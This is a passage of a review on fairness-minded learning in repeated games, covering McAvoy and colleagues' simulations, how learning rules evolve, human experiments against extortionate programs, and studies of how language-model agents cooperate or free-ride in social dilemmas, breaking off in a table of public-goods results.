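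The rise in p from 0 to 0.6 was partly luck. While Y always defects, p has no effect on either payoff, so X has no reason to prefer one value to another. But a candidate can change p and q together, so p can rise or fall at random each time X accepts a change in q. X keeps accepting such changes because its objectives favor different values of q. When q is 0, the payoffs are equal and X raises q to increase the total. When q is higher, X often lowers it to narrow the gap. As a result, p can keep changing at random until it exceeds q by more than 1/2, and then Y gains by cooperating.

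The pair can settle at full cooperation only if Y can't gain by defecting. If it can, Y's defections open a gap, and X responds by cooperating less after them. For memory-one strategies with b = 2 and c = 1, Y has nothing to gain if X's strategy satisfies

p<sub>CC</sub> = 1, p<sub>DD</sub> ≤ 1 − p<sub>CD</sub> and p<sub>DC</sub> ≤ 2(1 − p<sub>CD</sub>).

Many strategies meet these conditions. Tit-for-tat does, and so does a strategy that forgives 60% of the partner's defections (p<sub>CD</sub> = 0.6), provided p<sub>DD</sub> is at most 0.4 and p<sub>DC</sub> at most 0.8. In most simulation runs, both players ended up always cooperating after mutual cooperation, but their final responses to the other outcomes varied widely from run to run. FMTL therefore doesn't work by finding tit-for-tat or any other particular strategy.

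### Results in eight games

McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of learners from random strategies in the donation game and made the same comparison in other games. A run ended when neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentages of runs that ended with roughly efficient payoffs and with roughly equal payoffs.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Efficient: two self-interested | Efficient: one FMTL | Fair: two self-interested | Fair: one FMTL |
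|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% | >99% | >99% |
| Stag hunt, mutual defection is worst | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% | >99% | >99% |
| Stag hunt, taking turns is worst | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% | >99% | >99% |
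| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% | 27% | >99% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | >99% | >99% | 22% | >99% |
| Hero | 1, 3, 2, 0 | >99% | >99% | 32% | >99% |

In the prisoner's dilemmas, the high fairness scores of self-interested pairs mean little, since nearly all of them ended in mutual defection, with equal but low payoffs. The FMTL learner raised the total payoff in these games. In the hero game and the second version of Snowdrift, self-interested pairs were already efficient, and the FMTL learner instead made the players share the better role.

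To take turns, each player has to defect exactly when the other cooperates. The FMTL learner had no explicit information about whether taking turns would yield a higher payoff than constant cooperation. It still led its partner to take turns in nearly every run of the version of the prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best.

It did the same in a harmony game, where cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. With R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0, more than 99% of self-interested pairs settled on always cooperating, and each player earned 1. When one player was an FMTL learner, more than 99% of pairs took turns, and each player earned 1.25.

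In the second version of Snowdrift, average payoffs were slightly lower with one fairness-minded learner than with two self-interested ones, because a few more runs ended in mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives both players an equal payoff of 3, less than the 4.5 each gets from taking turns.

### When cooperating first lowers the total

FMTL gave much weaker results in two of the games because of their payoffs. The players' total is 2P if both defect and S + T if one cooperates while the other keeps defecting.

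| Game | Both defect (2P) | One cooperates (S + T) | Both cooperate (2R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt, mutual defection is worst | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Stag hunt, taking turns is worst | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 6 | 5 | 8 |

In the last two games, an FMTL learner whose partner always defects would lower the total payoff by cooperating, so it can't improve its efficiency objective by switching. It can't improve its fairness objective either, because the payoffs are already equal. The self-interested partner has no reason to cooperate first, so both keep defecting. Two FMTL learners get stuck in the same way. Each would accept mutual cooperation if they could switch together, but they revise their strategies one at a time.

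McAvoy and colleagues proved that mutual defection can trap a learner that maximizes the total only if S + T is at most 2P. In the two weak cases, the improvements from 3% to 20% and from 38% to 60% therefore came from pairs that never reached mutual defection. The theorem doesn't explain the remaining 10% of runs in the other stag hunt, where a lone cooperator raises the total from 4 to 5.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, had already found that one other-regarding learner can help in a stag hunt before the players settle. Their agents chose between hunting and foraging according to how likely they thought the partner was to hunt, rather than by reciprocating the partner's past moves. Suppose each player gets a reward of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging whatever the partner does, and −1 for hunting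 alone. A self-interested agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 2/3. For an agent that gives both players' rewards equal weight, the threshold is 1/3.

If both agents start out believing that the other will hunt with probability 1/2, two self-interested agents forage, and each becomes more certain that the other will forage too. If one agent is prosocial, it hunts, and its partner starts hunting as well once it has seen enough hunting to raise its belief above 2/3. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of pairs, making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. But if the prosocial agent is already fairly sure that its partner will forage, it forages too, since hunting alone would lower the total payoff from 2 to 0. FMTL has the same limit.

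### What each part of the rule contributes

Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner might exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. In McAvoy and colleagues' study, partners usually did exploit a learner that pursued only efficiency.

The reason is that the learner tries to maximize the total payoff at each step while treating its partner's strategy as fixed. With b = 2 and c = 1, the total payoff equals the sum of the two players' rates of cooperation. Against a partner with a reactive strategy, cooperating more often never lowers this sum, so the learner keeps raising its rate of cooperation, including after its partner defects. It ends up cooperating unconditionally while its partner defects, for a total of 1 out of a possible 2.

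The learner that pursued only fairness earned little for a different reason. When both agents defect, their payoffs are equal, so this learner cannot make the outcome any fairer.

The third variant kept the fairness objective but replaced the total with the learner's own payoff. Its results resembled those of two self-interested learners. When both players defect and earn the same, this learner behaves exactly like a self-interested one and does not cooperate first. Inequity-averse agents can get stuck in mutual defection for the same reason.

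FMTL thus needs the efficiency objective to cooperate first and the fairness objective to keep its partner from exploiting it. But the split it enforces doesn't have to be equal. McAvoy and colleagues also tried a coercive rule that raises the total only when the learner earns at least twice as much as its partner, and otherwise tries to restore that ratio. When a learner using this rule was paired with a self-interested one, it earned an average of 1.18 and its partner 0.59. The partner was still better off than under mutual defection, as it would be with a fixed extortioner. Nearly the same method can therefore lead a self-interested learner to cooperate on unequal terms, and outcomes under FMTL are equal because its designers chose that target.

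### Judging both payoffs

A self-interested learner only has to determine whether a change would raise its own payoff, while an FMTL learner also has to determine how the change would affect its partner's payoff. In the simulations, both learners compared exact payoffs, calculated from both players' strategies. McAvoy and colleagues point out that learners don't need exact payoffs, because they only have to determine whether a candidate strategy is better than the current one, not by how much. Setting the weight ω takes more information, since ω depends on the size of the payoff gap. FMTL still needs less information than LOLA, which also requires information about how the partner learns.

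Estimating payoffs from play would make the rule slower and less reliable. In step d of the example above, X lowered q from 0.1 to 0.04. To tell the two strategies apart from their results alone, X would have to play each for more than 100 rounds, and its partner might change strategy during that time.

The payoffs also have to be comparable. If one player's payoffs are in euros and the other's in cents, their sum and difference are meaningless until they are converted to the same currency unit. A partner that hid part of its earnings would appear poorer than it was, and the FMTL learner would then lower its own payoff to close a gap that didn't exist.

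### Choosing the tolerance for inequality

McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ separately for each game. They tried 100 values from 0.01 to 1, ran FMTL against a self-interested learner about 1,000 times for each value, and generally kept the one that gave the FMTL learner the highest average payoff. The results in the table therefore come from a rule tuned to both the game and the kind of partner.

The chosen values of σ ranged from 0.01 in one stag hunt, through 0.1 in the donation and hero games, to 1 in both of the other prisoner's dilemmas. Part of this variation reflects the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff in a game were ten times as large, σ would also have to be ten times as large for the learner to behave the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best, cooperating once with a defector opens a payoff gap of 10, compared with 3 in the donation game. With σ = 0.1,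 the learner would have almost no room to cooperate first in that game.

A single value, σ = 0.25, gave qualitatively similar results in all the main games, though not the best possible. This makes careful tuning less important, but those games all had payoffs between −1 and 9, so a learner entering an unfamiliar game would still need some idea of how large the payoffs were.

Other details of the rule mattered less. The results were similar with a different distribution of starting strategies and with another formula for ω that also falls as the gap grows. Changing the size of the learning steps changed how well each rule performed, but self-interested learning never outperformed FMTL.

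### When the players' positions differ

In the asymmetric donation game described earlier, each player loses 1 by helping, but Y's help gives X 5 while X's help gives Y only 2. Mutual cooperation therefore leaves X with 4 and Y with 1. Ordinary FMTL treats this as a large inequality and acts to reduce it. It still did much better against a self-interested learner than another self-interested learner did, but it didn't reliably reach mutual cooperation.

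McAvoy and colleagues repaired the rule by basing the fairness objective on the test described earlier, in which the players swap strategies:

V<sub>F</sub> = −½|π<sub>X</sub>(p, q) − π<sub>X</sub>(q, p)| − ½|π<sub>Y</sub>(p, q) − π<sub>Y</sub>(q, p)|.

Here p and q are whole strategies, and X's comes first in each pair. If both players always cooperate, swapping strategies changes nothing, so V<sub>F</sub> is 0, its highest possible value. Suppose instead that X always cooperates and Y does so half the time. Each earns 1.5, but if they swapped, X would earn 4.5 and Y nothing. V<sub>F</sub> is then −2.25, so this arrangement is unfair under the new objective even though the payoffs are equal. With the new objective, more than 99% of runs against a self-interested learner ended in mutual cooperation. In symmetric games, the new objective is the same as the old one.

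The repair works only if the two players have comparable actions. McAvoy and colleagues call a game weakly asymmetric if both players rank the outcomes in the same way once their actions are matched. The matching isn't always obvious. In the "battle of the sexes", two people would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers a boxing match and the other the ballet. One person's choice of boxing corresponds to the other's choice of ballet, because each is choosing their own favourite. If the players have different numbers of actions, or rank the outcomes differently, there may be no way to match them, and the formula doesn't apply.

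The new objective also requires more information. To work out what would happen after a swap, the learner must know its partner's strategy, or at least be able to predict how each of them would do in the other's place.

### More players

FMTL relies on one player changing another's incentives, which is easiest in pairs and becomes harder as a group grows. Two self-interested learners may also do poorly partly because they interact only as a pair. Besides their own population model, Wolfe and Plotkin cite one in which self-interested learners reach the best outcome through rare, random meetings in a large population. A fairness-minded learner adds less where self-interested learners can already cooperate.

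McAvoy and colleagues tested a version of FMTL in populations of 100 players who met in pairs and learned by copying one another. A self-interested player tended to copy others who earned more. An FMTL player tended to copy those whose games had a higher total payoff or a smaller gap, depending on which objective it had picked. Average payoffs for both types tended to rise with the number of FMTL players. But copying spreads strategies between the types, so a self-interested player could adopt a strategy that an FMTL player had developed. Even players that pursued only efficiency improved the outcome for everyone in these populations, though they were exploited in an isolated pair.

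Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations of 16 deep Q-learners. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Selfish agents were rewarded only with their own payoff. Moral agents received the pair's total payoff, a reward for equal payoffs, or a penalty for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate. Certain kinds of moral agent steered selfish agents towards more cooperation. However, earlier research that Tennant and colleagues cite found that partner choice can lead even purely selfish agents to cooperate, because defectors are chosen less often. Moral agents in such a population can also influence others through partner choice, which an FMTL learner with a single fixed partner can't do.

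### Partners that hold out or plan ahead

FMTL gets its best results in games with a partner that improves its own payoff in small steps, and does worse with one that never adapts. In the donation game, an FMTL learner paired with a permanent defector keeps cooperating occasionally, and each act lowers its payoff by 1. The fairness objective limits this loss but doesn't end it. Peysakhovich and Lerer similarly advised that their prosocial agents would do better to behave selfishly when the partner isn't adaptive enough.

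McAvoy and colleagues also simulated FMTL against the fixed extortioner and the fixed generous player from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment. A self-interested learner came to cooperate fully with both, but the FMTL learner cooperated fully only with the generous player, because cooperating with the extortioner increases the gap between their payoffs. The FMTL learner gained nothing by withholding cooperation, since the extortioner's strategy never changed.

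McAvoy and colleagues did not test FMTL against a shaper such as M-FOS, which can change its strategy and plan over many learning steps. The formula for ω suggests that such a partner might take advantage of FMTL by keeping a small lead. With σ = 0.1, an FMTL learner that earns 0.1 less than its partner still tries to raise the total payoff 61% of the time, so a small lead might not provoke much of a response. A large lead would quickly shift the learner toward its fairness objective. Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem also shows that no learning algorithm can do well with every adaptive partner.

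### A fairness-minded responder in the ultimatum game

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) examined one-sided fairness in the ultimatum game. The proposer offered the responder 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 out of a total of 1, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as the least it would accept. If the responder refused the offer, both got nothing.

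Both players were Q-learners with fixed roles. The proposer tried to increase only its own payoff. The responder kept two sets of estimates, one for its payoff and one for a fairness reward r, which it received whenever both players got the same amount. It chose the action with the highest combined value:

(1 − ω)Q<sub>payoff</sub> + ωQ<sub>fairness</sub>.

In this study, ω is a constant weight on fairness, whereas in FMTL it is the weight on efficiency and changes with the payoff gap.

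When the fairness reward r and its weight ω were low, the proposer learned to offer 0.3 and the responder learned to accept it. As r and ω rose, the pair moved to equal splits. The fairness reward can make refusing a low offer worthwhile. If the responder accepts 0.3, it gets 0.3 and no fairness reward. If it refuses, both players get 0, which counts as equal, so it receives r. Considering only the current round, the responder does better by refusing when ωr exceeds 0.3(1 − ω). With r = 0.5, this happens when ω is above 0.375. The proposer then earns nothing from a low offer and 0.5 from an equal one, so self-interest leads it to offer half.

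As with FMTL, one learner's concern for fairness changed which behavior gave its self-interested partner the highest payoff. The responder combined fairness with its own payoff, a mixture that achieved little in the donation game. It worked better in the ultimatum game because the proposer already wants a deal, so the responder only has to influence the terms. In the donation game, one player has to start cooperating at a loss, and neither fairness nor self-interest gives it a reason to do so. The ultimatum game's outcome became fairer, but the total payoff did not increase, since an accepted offer of 0.3 and an equal split both produce a total of 1.

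Zhang and colleagues also gave both players the fairness reward, and the results show again why equality alone is not enough. When the players cared only about fairness, the proposer always offered half, but the responder picked its minimum almost at random. It demanded 0.8 about as often as 0.3 or 0.5, although a demand of 0.8 left both players with nothing.

The size of the one-sided effect depends partly on what the proposer could remember. In the one-sided version, the proposer saw only its own last offer and, without any fairness reward, always settled on low offers. When both players could see each other's last moves, purely self-interested learners already chose the equal split about 85% of the time, so a fairness-minded responder would have had far less to improve.

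## Whether fairness-minded learning spreads, and whether people learn that way

An FMTL learner makes its self-interested partner better off too, and the partner earned at least as much as the FMTL learner on average in every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied. To test whether players therefore do best by staying selfish and letting others be fair, the researchers treated the learning rules themselves as strategies in a larger game. Each player uses its rule to revise its strategy against a fixed partner for n learning steps, and its score is then what its current strategy earns. The number n is called the learning horizon.

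### A game between learning rules

With a long horizon, the average payoffs in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 are roughly these:

| Player's rule | Partner is self-interested | Partner uses FMTL |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.06 | 1 |
| FMTL | 1 | 1 |

The 0.06 reflects the 6% of selfish pairs that end up cooperating and earn 1 each. Nearly all the others earn 0.

McAvoy and colleagues used the replicator equation to work out which rule spreads. It describes a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and a rule becomes more common if it earns more than the population average. If x is the share of players using FMTL, f<sub>F</sub> is their average payoff and f̄ is the average for the whole population, then

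dx/dt = x(f<sub>F</sub> − f̄).

In this example, FMTL learners always earn 1. Self-interested learners earn 1 from the share x of partners that use FMTL and 0.06 from the rest, for an average of 0.06 + 0.94x. The equation becomes

dx/dt = 0.94x(1 − x)².

The next table follows a population that starts with one FMTL learner in a thousand. The unit of time is arbitrary, since it depends on how quickly players change rules.

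| Share using FMTL | Average FMTL payoff | Average selfish payoff | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.53 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.906 | 19 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.991 | 118 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.999 | 1,077 |

FMTL can spread without earning more than a selfish partner because the equation compares average payoffs across the population, not the payoffs of the two players in a match. While FMTL is rare, almost everyone's partner is selfish, so FMTL spreads if its learners earn more from selfish partners than selfish learners earn from each other. Even if the selfish partner earned 1.2 and the FMTL learner only 0.8, that 0.8 would still be far more than the 0.06 a typical selfish learner earns.

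The last selfish learners disappear slowly because they almost always meet FMTL learners, so they earn nearly as much as everyone else. A tiny lasting advantage would keep some of them in the population. If selfish learners kept earning 1.01 against FMTL partners, who earned 0.99, the population would settle at about 1% selfish.

Selfish learners lose this protection if players interact only with their neighbours, because offspring live near their parents and selfish learners therefore tend to have selfish neighbours. McAvoy and colleagues used a formula for networks in which neighbours compete to fill a dead player's place and payoffs have only a small effect on who succeeds. If each player has four neighbours and the payoffs are those above, FMTL keeps an advantage of 0.47 even when selfish learners are very rare.

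McAvoy and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose a learning rule earns the highest possible average payoff when paired with itself, and at least matches selfish learners when paired with them. Selection then either favours that rule over selfish learning once the rule is common, or is neutral between them. Rules other than FMTL can meet these conditions, and the researchers didn't test FMTL against other alternatives to selfishness. The coercive rule described earlier earns 1.18 from a selfish partner, compared with 1 for FMTL, so it would spread faster at first in a selfish population. Its later success would depend on what coercive learners earn from each other.

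### Twenty steps and sixty steps

FMTL's advantage takes time to appear. All the learners start with random strategies, which earn an average of 0.5 in this game. Two selfish learners need time to drive each other's payoffs down to 0.06, and an FMTL learner may cooperate at a loss before its partner responds.

| Learning horizon in the donation game | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 steps | Selfish learning takes over |
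| About 20 to 60 steps | Whichever rule is common enough takes over |
| More than about 60 steps | FMTL takes over, even from a very small share |

Below 20 steps, choosing between the learning rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would earn more if everyone used FMTL, but each player earns more by being selfish. Between 20 and 60 steps, FMTL learners do better with each other than a selfish learner does with them, but a lone FMTL learner still can't invade a selfish population. In the prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is the worst pattern, a lone FMTL learner needs about 100 steps before it outperforms selfish pairs.

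Sixty learning steps is short compared with a full simulation, but it might take many thousands of rounds with the same partner, because learners that had to estimate payoffs from play could need hundreds of rounds for each comparison. If partners separate sooner, or players change their learning rules about as often as their strategies, selfish learning has the advantage.

Economists had studied how concern for others could evolve when only material payoffs determine who succeeds. In many of their models, such concern benefits those who have it because others can see it and respond to it. An FMTL learner's partner responds only to the learner's strategy, so it doesn't need to know the learner's objective. In the games McAvoy and colleagues studied, two selfish players could also sustain the outcomes that FMTL pairs reach, but FMTL makes players more likely to find them.

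### When fairness earns nothing extra

With long horizons, FMTL took over in every prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt that McAvoy and colleagues tried, and in the version of Snowdrift where mutual cooperation is best. It gained little or nothing in the hero game and in the version of Snowdrift where taking turns is best.

Selfish pairs are already efficient in both games, so FMTL only makes the sharing more equal. In the hero game, fixed roles give the players 3 and 2, and taking turns gives them an average of 2.5 each. A selfish learner is equally likely to end up in either role, so it also averages 2.5, and neither rule has an advantage. The same reasoning applies to Snowdrift, where fixed roles give 9 and 0 and taking turns gives an average of 4.5 each, but FMTL does slightly worse there because a few more of its pairs settle for mutual cooperation. With shorter horizons, selfish learners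 do clearly better in both games because they settle into a pattern sooner.

The replicator equation does not account for how unequal the payoffs are. If each extra unit of payoff added less to a player's success than the one before, a steady payoff of 4.5 would add more to success on average than an even chance of 9 or 0, and selection could favour FMTL in these games too.

### Imprecise learning can also pay

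The selfish learners in these simulations adopt every improvement they find and reject everything else. Evolution might not produce such precise learners. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied self-interested players that differ in how strongly payoffs affect their choices. The players meet in a series of single-round games. From time to time, one of them compares its current payoff, π, with the payoff π′ it would have earned from its other action, and switches with probability

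1 / (1 + exp[−β(π′ − π)]).

The parameter β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0, the player switches half the time regardless of payoffs, and at very high β it switches only if it would gain. Couto and colleagues started β at 0 and let it evolve, with offspring inheriting their parent's value apart from small random changes.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity kept rising, and the donation game shows why. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so a player with sensitivity β cooperates in a share 1/(1 + e<sup>β</sup>) of rounds. This share is 50% at β = 0, 12% at β = 2 and less than 1% at β = 5. When a player with β = 5 meets one with β = 2, the more sensitive player earns 0.23 and the other −0.11. More sensitive learners therefore spread, and as they do, average payoffs fall from 0.5 towards 0.

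In Snowdrift, by contrast, β stopped rising at about 5.6 in the evolving population. In one example, a player earns 1.5 by defecting while its partner cooperates, 1 if both cooperate, 0.1 by cooperating alone and 0 if both defect. Suppose a player with β = 2 is cooperating while a partner with β = 16 defects. Switching to defection would lower the less sensitive player's payoff by only 0.1, so it switches 45% of the time when it reconsiders. Both players then earn 0, and the more sensitive partner soon starts cooperating to gain 0.1. The less sensitive player now has the better role and is less likely to give it up by accident, because it would lose 0.5 by switching.

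In a stag hunt, the population split into players who chose almost at random and players who usually chose their best reply. The split raised average payoffs because the near-random players sometimes moved a pair out of mutual defection.

Both FMTL and noisy learning can therefore benefit a player, because the loss it accepts changes how its partner behaves. But noise in Snowdrift gives the player a larger share, whereas FMTL evens out the shares. Couto and colleagues also found games that favour some noise under four other learning rules. Their main model has no reciprocity, so it can't show how noisy selfish learners would fare against FMTL in a repeated game. In a small extension where players chose between always-defect and tit-for-tat, sensitivity could keep rising, settle at a limit or split the population, depending on how much the players valued the future.

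### Sixty rounds against a hidden program

If people learn only to raise their own payoffs, they should learn to cooperate with an extortioner, since cooperation is the best reply to extortion. Hilbe and colleagues tested this with 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for real money against a computer program that used a fixed extortionate or generous strategy. The students knew they would play many rounds with the same opponent, but they didn't know how many or that the opponent was a program.

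The strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs were the two strategies described earlier, each with a factor of 3. The mild versions had a factor of 1.5. A student who switched from always defecting to always cooperating would gain about €0.09 per round against the strongly extortionate program and €0.08 against the strongly generous one.

| | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
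| Students | 16 | 16 |
| Cooperation in the first three rounds | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Cooperation in the last three rounds | 33.3% | 85.4% |
| Cooperation over all 60 rounds | 29.6% | 70.3% |
| Program's average earnings per round | €0.192 | €0.237 |

The extortioner earned more than its human partners but less than the generous program. Students cooperated in 39.5% of rounds against the mild extortioner and 64.8% against the mild generous program, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.063).

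McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed these results and compared them with their simulations, in which a selfish learner gave in to the extortioner but an FMTL learner held back. The students' behaviour looked more like FMTL. However, each simulated learner had 100 chances to revise its strategy, while the students had only 60 rounds to work out what their opponent was doing, so the simulation predicts the direction of learning better than its speed.

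The experiment also can't show that people use FMTL in particular, because an inequity-averse learner would also refuse to cooperate fully with an extortioner and would accept a generous partner's terms. The results count against simple payoff maximization, but they don't show that people raise the total payoff when payoffs are equal, which is the other part of FMTL.

### Fairness, punishment, habit or confusion

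Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. Among students facing the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lowered the program's earnings by €0.029 per round and their own by €0.011. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than half of all participants said that equality had affected their decisions.

A self-interested person with no concern for fairness might also punish an opponent, refusing to cooperate in the hope of being offered better terms. The program could never offer them, but the students didn't know that. Such a person would differ from the selfish learner in the simulations only by expecting the opponent to adapt.

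Some students may have returned the treatment they received. Across all the programs, they cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it defected. A player who cooperated at those two rates would do so in about 33% of rounds with the strong extortioner and 65% with the strongly generous program, close to the actual 29.6% and 70.3%. This isn't an independent test, because the rates come from the same students and partly reflect the difference between the programs. Still, a habit of reciprocity could produce most of the gap in cooperation between the two programs without anyone comparing total earnings. Reciprocity fits less well with the rise in cooperation to 85.4% at the end of the generous games, which suggests that students were also learning.

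Another possibility is that the students were confused, since the programs acted partly at random. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous program was just as complex, yet students learned to cooperate with it. But the generous program was easier to figure out, because it always cooperated after a student did. The extortioner often didn't, so a student who tried cooperating a few times could easily conclude that cooperating didn't work.

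### When people know they face a computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested some of these explanations with 256 students at Zhejiang University. They used the same two strong strategies, varied the number of rounds, and told half the students that they faced a fixed computer program and the other half only that they faced a "fixed opponent". Each combination of strategy, length and information had 32 students.

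| Rounds | Knew it was a computer | Cooperation with the two programs | Trend under extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Higher with the generous program | No clear change |
| 60 | Yes | Higher with the generous program | No clear change |
| 500 | No | Higher with the generous program | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | 68.4% with extortion, 64.5% with generosity; no clear difference | Rose |

In this experiment, the gap disappeared only among people who knew that they faced a computer and played 500 rounds. In that group, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. The extortioner then earned 30% more than the generous program. McAvoy and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that the gap disappears when people know that they face a computer, which leaves out the number of rounds.

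Many people apparently need both a reason to stop resisting and enough time to discover that cooperating earns them more. Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, because students who didn't know they were playing a computer cooperated less with the extortioner as the 500 rounds went on. Nor can concern about being treated unfairly by another person, because the gap remained after 60 rounds even when students knew they were playing a computer.

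Telling people that their opponent is a computer removes both the person who would benefit unfairly and the hope that refusing to cooperate will change the opponent's behaviour. To separate these effects, researchers could have a fixed program play on behalf of a real person who receives its earnings. Anyone who still refused to cooperate could not be trying to get a better deal.

### Extortion between people

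People also resist human extortioners, but not always successfully. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), some players could earn a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, even though cooperating would have earned them more. The extortioners did not become more cooperative, and the bonus more than made up for what they lost.

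Unequal power can weaken resistance to extortion. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) gave some players more power than their partners. In one treatment, 13 of the 29 powerful players were classified as extortioners. They cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and their partners in 59.2%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for powerful players who didn't extort. Their partners earned 16.1 cents but cooperated no less than the partners of non-extortioners. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) also found that people tried to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, and in other games their attempts ended cooperation.

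Selfish learning may also describe people better in groups than in pairs. In public-goods games, several people decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and contributions usually decline. McAvoy and colleagues cite research that attributes this decline to people learning what pays them best. One reason for the difference could be that each player has less influence in a larger group.

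## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

Most of the learners described so far began with random strategies or constant defection. A language model often cooperates when first placed in a social dilemma, because it has learned from human writing and its developers have trained it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This might keep language models from ending up in mutual defection, as small self-interested networks tend to.

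While a model's parameters stay fixed, its play depends on its prompt. During a game, the prompt also contains a growing record of past moves, so the model can adjust to its co-player without training, as the sequence models of Weis and colleagues did. Further training changes the parameters. A model that cooperates when first prompted may stop after a few defections, or learn during training that defecting earns more reward.

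### Cooperation that depends on wording

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and the models answered with only an action, without reasoning. The three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest almost always defected.

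The researchers then changed the prompt in stages. They removed the game's name and the statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium, rescaled the payoffs, and finally replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Model | Named game | Unnamed, rescaled, original labels | Unnamed, rescaled, Circle and Square |
|---|---|---|---|
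| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The last two columns differ only in the labels, so the larger models' near-constant cooperation depended on how the labels were worded. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, these three models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether five newer models, of the kind companies might deploy in large numbers, cooperate for a reason. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the contributions reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. At p = 0.1, the group does best if nobody contributes, which leaves each player with 36 units on average.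 At p = 0.9, contributing nothing leaves an average of only 4, so it is much better for each player to contribute an equal share of the target, 20 units, and keep the other 20.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. In the original experiment, which had the same rules, people responded to risk. Half of their groups reached the target at p = 0.9, and none did at p = 0.1. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, although this lowered their own payoff and helped nobody.

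The researchers then told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total contribution per player when copies of the same model played together.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
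| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini still contributed 20 at p = 0.1, but neither it nor concern for others can explain the contributions at zero risk. These models seem to default to an equal share rather than pursue an objective that includes others' payoffs. However, the selfish prompt had only one wording, and each condition had only ten games.

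Newer models do not always use cooperative language either. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini agents could attack or do nothing. Public messages made war less common overall, but nearly half of GPT-5's messages contained arguments based on dominance or the advantage of striking first.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared ordinary models with models trained to reason at length before answering. Between January and March 2025, they ran 15-round public-goods games, each with seven copies of one model. Players could choose between a group that allowed members to pay to reward or punish one another and a group that didn't. Every player received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. If all seven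 players were in one group, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gave. The prompt didn't give the players a goal.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
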